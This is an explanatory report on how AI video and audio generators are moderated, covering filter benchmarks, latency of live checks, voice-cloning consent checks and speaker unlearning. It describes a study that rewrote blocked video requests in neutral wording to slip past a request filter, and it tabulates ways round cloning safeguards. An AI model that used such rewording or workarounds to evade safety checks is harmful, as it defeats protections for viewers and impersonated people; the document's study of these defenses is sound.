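Independent researchers have built their own video filters, which others can test. SafeWatch, a model from Chen and colleagues, takes a service's rules in plain language and explains which ones a video breaks. General-purpose models can give too much weight to rules near the end of a long list, so SafeWatch processes each rule separately. For each rule, it then keeps the most relevant parts of the picture. Discarding up to 90% of the visual information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

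On the AI-generated videos in the researchers' own benchmark, SafeWatch identified the right category of harm 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. SafeWatch was less reliable when the researchers rewrote the rules to allow one kind of content that they normally banned. Its accuracy across the whole benchmark was then 64.5%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o.

A newer filter combines a fast check with a slower one that reasons, much as OpenAI does for some subjects. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) trained a very small classifier to judge videos quickly from the internal state of a video model. If the classifier's confidence is at least 90%, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise, another program describes each frame in words, and the video model reasons about the descriptions and the video before deciding. The fast check takes about 0.04 seconds and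 the slow one about 5 seconds. The average was 1.76 seconds, which suggests that roughly a third of the test videos needed the slow check.

Nahin and colleagues compared their filter with others on the AI-generated videos from Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the share of videos that each filter put in the right category.

| Filter | Sexual | Violence | Misinformation | Harmless | Average, all seven categories |
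|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 16.4% | 90.8% | 59.1% |
| SafeWatch | 88.0% | 71.1% | 50.2% | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SafeLens, quick check only | 93.6% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 87.6% | 73.1% |
| SafeLens, both checks | 92.3% | 65.7% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.7% |

SafeLens has the best average, but a video service could hardly use it as it is, because it labeled about one in five harmless videos as harmful. In the earlier example of a million requests, that would mean about 205,000 wrong blocks, compared with 92,000 for GPT-5.4 or SafeWatch. The benchmark's harmless videos may be harder to judge than ordinary requests, but the comparison between the filters would still matter. The slow check raised accuracy on most kinds of harm but lowered it on harmless videos.

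Much of SafeLens's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from misinformation and other categories whose boundaries depend on the judgment of the benchmark's creators. Nahin and colleagues trained their filter on examples from the same dataset, so it could learn those boundaries, while GPT-5.4 had to infer them from the written policy. The scores also count it as a mistake when a filter labels a violent video as abuse, even though a service that bans both would still block the video. The scores therefore understate how well all the filters block harmful videos.

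AI models wrote most of the dataset's labels, and people checked only samples. Nahin and colleagues reviewed some videos at random and found several with wrong labels. They estimated how each training example affected accuracy on a separate set of videos and removed the examples that lowered it. Their final training set had 48,000 videos, 2.4% of the original two million. SafeWatch also did much worse in their test than in Chen and colleagues' own, where it averaged 72.0%. The drop would be larger if Nahin and colleagues had left harmless videos out of their average.

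Zhu and colleagues' filter, GuardReasoner-Omni, can examine both pictures and sound, including the tone of voice and background noise that a transcript leaves out. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 100 as a perfect score. The larger version averaged 81.2 on video tests and 86.0 on audio tests, but its results varied widely. It scored almost 100 on spoken versions of openly harmful requests and only 45.4 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. On SafeSora, which pairs prompts with AI-generated videos and is the closest test to the task of a filter like Sora's, it scored 57.9, the best result of any model tested. None of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues list combines video with sound, although a filter for current generators has to judge both together.

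## How can speech and live video be checked while they are being produced?

A service can block a finished video before anyone watches it, but it can't take back live speech or video that a user has already heard or seen. Developers of live systems can delay the output until it has been checked, which makes the model slower to respond. Or they can release it immediately and cut it off if the check finds a problem, but some harmful material may have reached the user by then.

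### What half a second costs

GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to begin a spoken reply, about as long as a person takes. Holding the sound back for a half-second check would have raised the average to 820 milliseconds. The same delay would probably do more harm in a full-duplex model, because a murmur of agreement that arrives half a second late can sound like an interruption.

If the developer doesn't hold the sound back, a listener hears about one word before the check finishes, assuming a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A viewer of live video sees 12 frames in the same half second at 24 frames a second, the rate of the real-time models listed in Runway's *Research Papers*. One word of a scam does little damage because a scam takes many sentences, but a slur can be a single word, and a viewer can save a single frame of video.

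A developer can avoid adding a delay for every piece of output by checking each piece while the model produces the next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a text model whose average answer came in 16 short pieces. The filter took 36 milliseconds to check each piece, so pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the answer. Running each check while the model wrote the next piece cut the added time to 36 milliseconds, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. This worked as long as writing a piece took longer than checking one.

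The user still has to wait for the first piece, and in speech that wait could be long. Yu and colleagues' pieces averaged ten tokens, perhaps seven or eight words, which take about three seconds to say. A voice model that produced sound only at playback speed would be silent for those three seconds. Yu and colleagues also point out that sound has no explicit sentence boundaries, so a developer would need another way to decide where each piece ends.

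Shorter pieces reduce the wait but give the filter less to judge. According to *FreoStream* (2026), filters that read unfinished text often block sensitive but harmless answers, because the words that would show they are harmless haven't arrived yet. They also miss some harmful ones. Training on unfinished answers helps. When Yu and colleagues trained their filter only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of the unsafe answers in one test within two sentences. Adding partial answers raised this to 88.7%. Across five tests, the filter wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless answers at some point.

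### Reading the transcript as the model speaks

A chain of separate programs avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests this design for services that need to approve an answer before speaking it.

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a check for speech-to-speech models that runs on the transcript of the reply as the model generates it, by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. OpenAI says the model usually produces the transcript faster than the speech plays, so the check can often stop unsafe words before the user hears them.

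How often a check can stop harmful speech before the listener hears it depends on how far the transcript is ahead of the audio. If the first check needs a hundred characters, it needs about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech. If the transcript arrived four times as fast as the speech, the listener would have heard about four words when that check began. The check might well stop a dangerous set of instructions, but not an insult at the start of the reply. A full-duplex model such as Moshi leaves even less time, because it generates its text and sound together in steps of 80 milliseconds.

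The transcript of the user's speech is less helpful because it can arrive after the model has begun to answer, and OpenAI advises developers to treat it as a rough guide to what the user said. A developer can stop the model from answering automatically and inspect the request first, but then the user has to wait.

In 2024, OpenAI ran a general classifier on GPT-4o's transcripts to block replies in certain severe categories. A second check, which blocked erotic and violent speech, used only the transcript of the user's request. If a user asked for an innocent story and the model made it erotic, the second check would miss it, although the general classifier might still have caught explicit words in the reply. Neither check could catch sounds such as a scream or a moan, because both used only transcripts.

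OpenAI built filters to block music in GPT-4o's audio, and it ran a classifier during generation that compared the model's voice with the approved one. So checking live sound was already practical in 2024, but OpenAI described no such check for screams or sexual sounds.

The words in a transcript may also be wrong. Ivry and Watanabe had a text model, Llama, rate the safety of conversations from 0 to 1. They replaced one turn of each safe conversation with an unsafe one and measured how far the average rating fell, using the level of severity that lowered it least. With perfect transcripts, the rating fell by 0.457. With transcripts from a good speech recognizer, which got about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, it fell by only 0.282. They suggest that the judgment often depends on a few words, so one error can remove the evidence. With a weaker recognizer, which got about 5% wrong,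 the fall was about the same (0.288), which suggests that the number of errors matters less than which words they affect. Several models that could also take in sound reacted differently to the faulty transcripts, and one became better at detecting unsafe turns.

### What GPT-Live does when a check finds a problem

OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's during a GPT-Live conversation. The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. OpenAI ends the call only in higher-risk cases.

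Mistakes do less harm when a system has milder options than ending the call. A system that could only end calls would need strong evidence before acting, or it would cut off many harmless conversations. One that can steer a reply can act on weaker evidence, such as a transcript that may still change. Hanging up on someone who talks about suicide could also make things worse, whereas a crisis line number can stay on the screen after the voice has stopped.

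OpenAI has added automated monitors that can interrupt and end calls about biological and chemical dangers. After repeated abuse, they can also "degrade user experience", though OpenAI doesn't explain what that involves.

OpenAI designed these live checks to be on par with its protections for text, but it has published no figures that would show whether they are, such as how often they catch harmful speech, how long they take or how many harmless calls they interrupt. The red teamers tested GPT-Live with the checks switched off, so their findings don't show how well the checks work. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the checks analyze the sound or only transcripts.

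### AudioGuard: checking the sound as well as the words

AudioGuard, the filter that Kang and colleagues introduced in April 2026, shows how a check could do both by splitting the work between two programs that can run at the same time.

SoundGuard analyzes the recording directly. It adds a small classifier to a network trained to tell speakers apart, which Kang and colleagues left mostly unchanged. It scores each recording from 0 to 1 for each cue, including a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and six kinds of sound, such as gunfire, distress and sexual sounds.

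The other program, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a small language model called TextGuard, which scores it for 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation. Kang and colleagues made TextGuard more tolerant of transcription errors by using one program to read its training texts aloud and another to transcribe the speech. This raised its accuracy on their speech clips from 90.2% to 93.6%.

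A set of rules then combines the scores. A rule applies when

s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every content risk l in the rule

where *s* is a score from SoundGuard, *c* is a score from TextGuard, and τ (tau) is the threshold for that score. Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice and both thresholds are 0.5. A child reading a bedtime story might score 0.9 for the voice and 0.02 for sexual content, so the rule wouldn't apply. If the sexual content score were 0.8, the service would block the clip. Another rule could block sexual sounds whatever the words.

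Each service can write its own rules, which may allow a clip, block it or send it to a person for review. A voice-cloning company could use SoundGuard alone to screen uploaded recordings for famous voices, while a voice assistant would need both programs. Services can change their rules without retraining either program.

#### How Kang and colleagues tested it

Kang and colleagues' benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 clips in English. To make the speech clips, they had language models write lines suited to podcasts, calls and live streams, then turned the lines into speech using cloned celebrity voices, children's voices and others. They took the other sounds from public recordings and sound-effect libraries, and mixed some of them with speech. Three people checked the clips, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. For the other 16 languages, they machine-translated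 1,350 of the examples and generated the speech again.

They compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to act as safety judges. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words. The averages below cover the benchmark's three parts and four older tests, one of which Kang and Li had helped create.

| Filter | Speech | Sounds without words | Clips made with ElevenLabs | Average of all seven tests | Seconds per clip |
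|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 1.83 |

AudioGuard beat Gemini 3 by an average of 25 percentage points on its creators' own benchmark, but by only 4 on the four older tests.

Gemini 3 scored low on speech because it failed to identify the speaker, not because it misunderstood the words. It judged the words correctly in 93.4% of the speech clips, almost exactly as often as TextGuard. Kang and colleagues give the results for each combination of voice and content only as a chart, but they describe the same pattern in general models, which often recognized the harmful words and missed the child's or celebrity's voice. This was especially clear when a celebrity's voice delivered misinformation or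 terrorist content.

Part of that gap may come from deliberate refusals. The prompt asked each model to name the celebrity, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. If GPT-Audio had similar training, its refusals would have lowered its score. A service that used AudioGuard would be running a system that recognizes thousands of people by voice, which raises the privacy concern behind OpenAI's rule.

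Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On the ElevenLabs clips, SoundGuard alone was right 79.0% of the time, yet AudioGuard scored 89.0% on a measure that requires getting both the sound and the words right. For sounds without words, where only the sound counts, Gemini 3 scores 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in another. AudioGuard scores highest whichever figures are correct, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

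#### Languages, noise and speed

Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard only on English. It improved on the untrained model in all 17 languages, but its F1 score, out of 100, was 86.2 in English, 69.2 in French and 56.2 in Hindi. A service that relied on it would protect Hindi speakers much less effectively than English speakers.

Background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%. Changing the thresholds had a larger effect. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5 and stayed above 80% at 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. Kang and colleagues don't separate missed harm from false alarms in these results, so a developer can't work out how many harmless conversations AudioGuard would interrupt.

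AudioGuard took less than half as long as Gemini 3, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor, while Gemini's time includes the internet connection. They also timed complete clips rather than live conversations. Holding back each of GPT-4o's replies for 1.42 seconds would have raised its average response time to about 1.7 seconds. Releasing the sound immediately would have let three or four words through, plus whatever the model said while the filter collected enough sound to judge. A developer could check shorter pieces of audio, but SoundGuard would probably recognize voices less reliably from a fraction of a second of sound.

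### Live video

Real-time video models generate each frame as the user watches and respond to what the user says or does. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) presents one such product, a character that users can talk with, as already available. In September 2026, Runway described its plan for checking more powerful live models.

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway checks live video. Runway first checks the user's request, as it does for ordinary videos. Once the stream begins, it sends frames to CoPE-B, a moderation model that Zentropi built for speed, and stops the stream if the model finds prohibited content. Each check takes less than half a second on average. Before the user can download or share the video, Runway checks it again as a whole, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context.

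In Runway's own tests of this arrangement, the check on the request stopped the most problematic content, but some borderline requests passed and produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell puts the exposure at less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another, which means up to 24 or 12 frames at 24 frames a second. Some checks must also take longer than the average. The final check comes too late to prevent these glimpses, and a user can keep the video without downloading it by recording the screen.

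McDowell doesn't give error rates or say how many frames Runway checks each second. He also doesn't mention any check on sound, although one of Runway's live models, GWM Worlds 2, generates sound as well as pictures.

#### Measuring what the viewer sees

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on a small live generator and counted the harmful frames that a viewer would see before each defense stopped the stream. The generator made silent five-second videos of 81 frames and released them in chunks of about 12 frames.

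The most accurate defense was a video language model that checked every chunk as a short clip. Running it that often takes a lot of compute, so Cao and colleagues also built a lighter first check, called a guard. The guard scores each chunk from the generator's internal state, before the frames exist. The video model checks the frames only if the score is high, and the chunk is held until that check is finished.

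| Defense | Harmful frames seen, unsafe requests | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Image classifier, two frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Image classifier, every frame | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Guard alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks the guard flags | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

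Combining the guard with the video model cut the number of frames checked to a fifteenth and let through only 1.44 more harmful frames. It also cut the checking time per stream from 1.85 seconds to 0.56, which matters when the viewer has to wait for the check. These reductions depended on the guard choosing the right chunks. When Cao and colleagues did the same amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames.

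The image classifier missed a lot of harmful content even when it checked every frame, partly because it can't detect harm that depends on the order of events. The combined defense also did worst on harmful actions of this kind, and it did best on pornography.

The results probably overstate the video model's performance, because Cao and colleagues also used it as one of five detectors to label which chunks were harmful. Fifty people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.1% of the harmful labels but found that the detectors had missed about 17% of the harmful chunks. Viewers would therefore have seen somewhat more harm than the table shows.

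#### Why checking the request isn't enough

A language model that read only the requests blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe ones in this test, and the other eight produced no harmful frames. But every request openly described the unsafe content. Cao and colleagues then had the same language model rewrite the blocked requests as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. Within eight attempts, 154 of the rewritten requests got past the filter. Without another defense, viewers of those videos would have seen an average of 14.93 harmful frames. The guard and video model together reduced this to 2.59, although they removed none of the disturbing imagery that appeared at the very start of a stream.

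Requests with no bad intent can still produce harmful video. Cao and colleagues wrote plainly harmless requests about risky subjects, and their detectors found harmful frames in 23.8% of the resulting videos, compared with 2.7% for ordinary requests. Blocking these requests would be wrong because the users asked for nothing harmful, so the service has to check the video as it is produced.

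## How are models kept from speaking in another person's voice?

Most checks on live speech and video look for content that would be harmful from anyone. With voice cloning, the words can be harmless and the only problem is whose voice says them. An assistant like ChatGPT needs only a handful of voices, so its developer can treat any other voice as an error. A company that sells voice cloning has a harder job, because it has to let customers copy voices and therefore needs a way to find out whether each voice's owner agreed.

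### How a short recording sets the voice

Some text-to-speech models can copy a voice from a three-second recording, without any training on that speaker. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) works with one of them, Voicebox. Voicebox's developers hid parts of recordings and trained the model to predict the missing sound from the text and the surrounding sound. A recording usually has one speaker, so the best prediction is more speech in the same voice, and the model could learn this without labels showing who was speaking.

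To clone a voice, a user supplies a recording as the visible part and new text for the gap, and the model fills the gap with that text spoken in the same voice. VALL-E works similarly, predicting codec tokens that continue those of the recording.

This probably also explains why GPT-4o occasionally switched to the user's voice during testing, although OpenAI gave no cause. In a spoken conversation, the model predicts the next sound from earlier audio that includes the user's speech. If it continues that speech instead of replying, it will naturally continue in the user's voice.

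### How OpenAI keeps GPT-4o in one voice

OpenAI lets GPT-4o use only preset voices, which it created with voice actors. It puts a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. In post-training, every audio example of an ideal answer used the voice from that sample. This trains the model to copy the voice in the system message rather than the user's, using the same ability that makes voice cloning possible.

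Training made the model less likely to imitate another person's voice but didn't eliminate the problem, so OpenAI added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model is speaking. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. The classifier doesn't need to identify the person being imitated, so it protects private people as well as celebrities.

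In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English, and 0.95 and 1.0 in other languages. The test material included other preset voices, human recordings, and clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt. OpenAI says the system caught every "meaningful" deviation, but doesn't define the word or give the number of clips. If there were 100 deviations and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The results are also for whole conversations, so they don't show how many words a listener hears in the wrong voice before the system cuts the model off.

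Because the model rarely slips into another person's voice in real use, wrong cut-offs probably make up a larger share of all cut-offs there than the 4% or 5% in the test. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary and said it was working on the problem.

GPT-Live followed the rules on voice cloning by default when red teamers tested it, but OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts or failures. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-Live still has a voice-matching classifier.

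### How software compares two voices

OpenAI hasn't published how its classifier works. The usual method starts with a network trained to tell speakers apart, which turns each recording into a list of numbers, often called a speaker embedding or voice profile. Recordings of one person should give profiles that point in similar directions, whatever the person says. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity:

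similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their vector lengths, so the score depends only on direction. A score of 1 means the profiles point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

Real profiles have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose an approved voice has the profile (2, 1, 2), and the model produces a clip with the profile (2, 2, 1). Each profile has a length of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A second clip has the profile (1, 2, −2), which gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 and a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the first clip and block the second.

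Real scores are less tidy. Kim and colleagues compared 100 random pairs of recordings by the same speaker and 100 pairs by different speakers:

| | Average similarity | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Different speakers | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

A threshold of 0.57 would reject a quarter of the genuine matches, and a threshold of 0.17 would accept a quarter of the false ones. A threshold around 0.4 would avoid most errors of both kinds. OpenAI's task is probably easier, because the company knows exactly what each preset voice should sound like and can collect as many samples as it wants.

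Voice comparison shows whose voice a recording resembles, but not whether a person or a machine produced it. Voicebox's clones of speakers absent from its training data had an average similarity score of 0.649 against the original recordings, almost the same as the score for two real recordings of one person. A service that uses voice comparison to check consent therefore has to account for clones that pass the check.

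### What cloning services ask of their customers

Services that sell cloning can use several checks, and each leaves a way round it.

| Check | What it requires | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The user ticks a box claiming the right to clone the voice | Lie |
| Recorded consent | Someone reads a consent statement aloud | Read it in another voice, if the service doesn't compare the two |
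| Matched consent | The voice in the statement matches the voice in the sample | Have a clone from another service read the statement |
| Block list | The sample doesn't match a listed public figure | Clone someone who isn't on the list |
| Vetted access | The company approves each customer | Give false information, or use a less careful service |

In 2025, the American consumer organization Consumer Reports tested six services by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript required the investigators to record a consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass. Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat better than those of the first four services,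 but not reliable.

Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs was one of the few services to charge for a clone. A payment may help investigators trace a user, and may have done so in the case of the fake Biden call, but it doesn't show that the speaker consented to the clone. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and for stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection law.

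The audit covered only six companies and is now well over a year old, and no comparable test of several services seems to have followed. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and law students at UCLA filed a complaint about one of the six, Speechify, with the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. They allege that Speechify makes convincing impersonations remarkably easy, with "virtually no meaningful safeguards" against fraud. The complaint presents one side's case, but it matches what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

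#### Stricter rules at some companies

For some uses, ElevenLabs has stricter checks than the ticked box described in the audit. It has required customers who want its higher-quality "professional" clones to read a text aloud so that it can compare their voice with the samples. Since 2024 it has also tried to block clones of some political candidates. The company accepts in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that people could use expressive voice AI to deceive voters. Sood reports in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (2026) that the company has also adopted Google's audio watermark, but a watermark can only help to identify a clone after someone has made it.

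Microsoft and OpenAI have relied more on choosing their customers. Microsoft has required companies to apply for its custom voice service and to supply a recorded statement from the speaker, which Microsoft compares with the training recordings. When OpenAI announced its cloning model, Voice Engine, in March 2024, it gave only a small group of partners access, and they had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent.

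OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) bans developers from using the speech from its newer voice models for spam or deception, and requires them to tell people they are talking to an AI unless that is already obvious. OpenAI also runs classifiers that can halt a conversation. These rules may discourage scams, but criminals can ignore the disclosure requirement.

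#### The limits of a block list

A block list works by comparing each uploaded sample with the profiles of people whom the service has decided to protect. The longer the list, the more often an innocent customer will match someone on it. Suppose the chance that an ordinary person's voice wrongly matches any one public figure is 1 in 100,000. With 6,000 figures on the list, roughly the number AudioGuard can recognize, and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong match is

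1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%

About one customer in 17 would be unable to clone their own voice. The service could raise the threshold, but it would miss more clones of the people on the list. Most relatives whose voices scammers imitate will never be on such a list.

Platforms can also compare voices after publication. In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to its tool for finding AI imitations of its creators, to make the tool's matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). This can help a creator find a fake on YouTube, but it doesn't help a family that receives a fraudulent phone call.

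### Google's restriction on changing speech

Video generators can clone voices too. Google DeepMind held back speech editing when it released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the company is still testing how to offer the feature responsibly.

Google lets users create avatars that speak in the user's own voice. Users must first record themselves saying a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. If the numbers change each time, a user can't upload an old recording of someone else. A user could still read the numbers in a cloned voice, so the check also depends on whether Google can detect synthetic speech.

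The restriction seems still to hold. Google's documentation for version 1.1 lists voice editing as unsupported and closes several other routes to the same result:

- Developers can't upload a recording as a reference for a voice.
- If they upload a video as a reference for a person's appearance, the model ignores its sound.
- They can't extend an uploaded video of someone talking by adding more dialogue.

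The last rule matters because the model extends a video by using the final ten seconds as context and keeping the characters and sound consistent. Continuing a real person's speech would therefore amount to cloning their voice. Google allows added dialogue when the model generated the original video.

The improvements Nangia highlights for version 1.2 don't include speech editing. But these limits apply only to the service. The underlying model can still change speech, and Google could lift the restriction without retraining it.

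### Removing chosen speakers from a model

Some researchers have tried to make the model itself unable to copy particular people. Kim and colleagues first measured how much it helps to leave those people out of the training data. They chose ten speakers from a collection of about 50,000 hours of English recordings and retrained Voicebox from scratch without them. The average similarity between the cloned voices and the speakers' real voices fell only slightly, from 0.708 to 0.687.

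Their own method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, trains the model to ignore the voice in certain recordings. It starts from the fact that Voicebox produces a random voice when it receives text but no recording. For each of the ten speakers, the original model reads the text in a random voice, and a copy of the model learns to produce that speech even when it also receives the speaker's recording:

new model(speaker's recording, text) ≈ original model(text)

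The random voice makes the change harder to reverse. If the new model always raised the speaker's pitch, for example, someone could lower it and recover the original voice.

The copy also continues its ordinary training on other speakers, so that it doesn't forget how to clone in general. The total error it minimizes is

L = 0.2 × L_others + 0.8 × L_removed

where *L*_others measures its mistakes on the speakers it should still copy, and *L*_removed measures how far it is from the random-voice target.

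The table compares this method with retraining from scratch and with a cruder method that pushes the model's output for the ten speakers as far as possible from the original. The last column shows how many words a speech recognizer got wrong, which indicates whether the speech was still intelligible.

| Version of the model | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, removed speakers |
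|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its earlier output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The cruder method mostly taught the model to produce noise. Teacher-Guided Unlearning kept the speech clear and did little damage to other voices. Its similarity score of 0.169 is close to the top of the middle range for two different people, so the new voices were still slightly more like the removed speakers than a stranger's voice would usually be. Listeners noticed little resemblance after the change, and the similarity rating from 25 people fell from 4.44 to 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 5.

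The method also worked for one speaker who had not been in the training data, lowering the similarity score from 0.678 to 0.186. It did little harm to people who sounded like one of the removed speakers, lowering their score only from 0.637 to 0.622. But Kim and colleagues removed at most ten people at once, with about 20 minutes of speech from each. A company with thousands of requests would need far more recordings and have to retrain the model repeatedly.

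#### Suppressing a voice without retraining

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, tried to avoid that cost. Their method, TruS, needs only one recording of the person and changes the model's internal activity while it generates speech. They first averaged this activity over 30 other speakers to get a typical pattern, *P*. For a person who has opted out, the difference between their pattern, *X*, and the typical one gives a direction, *S*, that represents what is distinctive about their voice:

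S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

The system then subtracts the part of the activity that lies along this direction:

X_new = X − 1.2 (X · S) S

If that part had a size of 5, TruS would subtract 6 and leave −1, moving the model slightly past neutral. TruS does this only in the layers and at the steps where the person's voice differs most from the typical pattern, because changing all of them made the words less clear.

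Lee and colleagues tested TruS on another published model, F5-TTS, and ran Teacher-Guided Unlearning on the same model for comparison.

| Method | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Training time on two graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.678 | – |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | None |

TruS doesn't affect other speakers because the system turns it on only for people who have opted out. It worked about as well for speakers who weren't in the training data, lowering similarity to their voices from 0.668 to 0.488, though the recognizer's errors rose from 2.0% to 3.3% of words. In a separate test on acted emotional speech, TruS left the emotion almost unchanged.

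But 0.48 is a modest result. If the scores are comparable with Kim and colleagues' measurements, it is closer to the average for the same person (0.66) than to the average for two different people (0.09). Lee and colleagues' main tests used automatic scores, so they don't show whether a relative would still recognize the voice.

It's also unclear why Teacher-Guided Unlearning reached 0.169 in its developers' test and only 0.510 in this one. Lee and colleagues used the published code, but the method may need different settings for F5-TTS, and they had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Until someone repeats the comparison independently, the low figure shows only what is possible on one model.

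Before TruS can suppress a voice, the service has to recognize that an uploaded recording belongs to someone who has opted out. That requires the same kind of voice comparison as a block list, with the same errors. Once the service has recognized the person, it could refuse the request instead, which would protect them better than a clone that still partly resembles them.

Both methods are weaker when a model's weights are published, as is concept erasure in video. A user could run the model without TruS, and someone with enough recordings of a removed speaker could presumably retrain the model to undo Teacher-Guided Unlearning.

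### Publishing a model without the cloning part

Developers can also withhold the model, or the part of it that copies voices. Kim and colleagues name Voicebox and VALL-E as models that remain closed or restricted. Their own experiment shows that this protection is limited. They trained a working Voicebox from its published description and public recordings, and its clones scored 0.649, compared with the original developers' reported 0.662.

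In July 2025, Kyutai published a text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a numerical profile. As a compromise, Kyutai withheld the network that makes such a profile from a recording and offered a collection of ready-made voices instead. People could run the model on their own computers but had no simple way to give it a new voice. This is a stronger barrier than a ticked box because a user can't get past it by lying. A skilled user might still train a replacement for the missing network or retrain the model on one person's speech.

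Withdrawing a model after release is less effective. Microsoft published VibeVoice, which can generate long conversations between several speakers, in August 2025. In early September it disabled the code repository, saying that people had used the software in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. By then other people had made copies, which Microsoft couldn't recall.

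## How is a real person's face protected in generated video?

A video generator can copy a face from a single photograph, whereas copying a voice normally takes a recording of it. Most people appear in photographs that others can find, so a video service has to decide whose pictures it will accept and whose names users may type in prompts. It can choose among four basic rules.

| Rule | What the service must find out | Who is still at risk | What users lose |
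|---|---|---|---|
| Block all real people | Whether the person shown is real | Anyone the filter mistakes for an invented character | Family videos, documentaries, satire, videos of themselves |
| Block public figures | Whether the person is well known | Private people | Satire and drama about famous people |
| Require verified consent | Whether the person shown has agreed | Anyone whose consent a user manages to fake | Videos of people who can't or won't agree |
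| Accept the user's word | Whether the user ticked the box | Anyone whose photograph a dishonest user has | Very little |

Services can combine these rules and also limit what a video shows a person doing. For example, a service could let a user generate a video of a friend on a stage but not one of her undressed.

### How OpenAI's rules for Sora changed

In December 2024, OpenAI allowed only some Sora users to upload pictures of people and barred pictures of children. Artists who had tried the feature valued it as a creative tool, but OpenAI wanted to watch how people used it before offering it to everyone.

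OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social app on September 30, 2025, and required verified consent for videos showing a real person. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short video with sound in the app to make a "cameo", later renamed a "character". OpenAI said it would block videos of any other real person, and it restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people.

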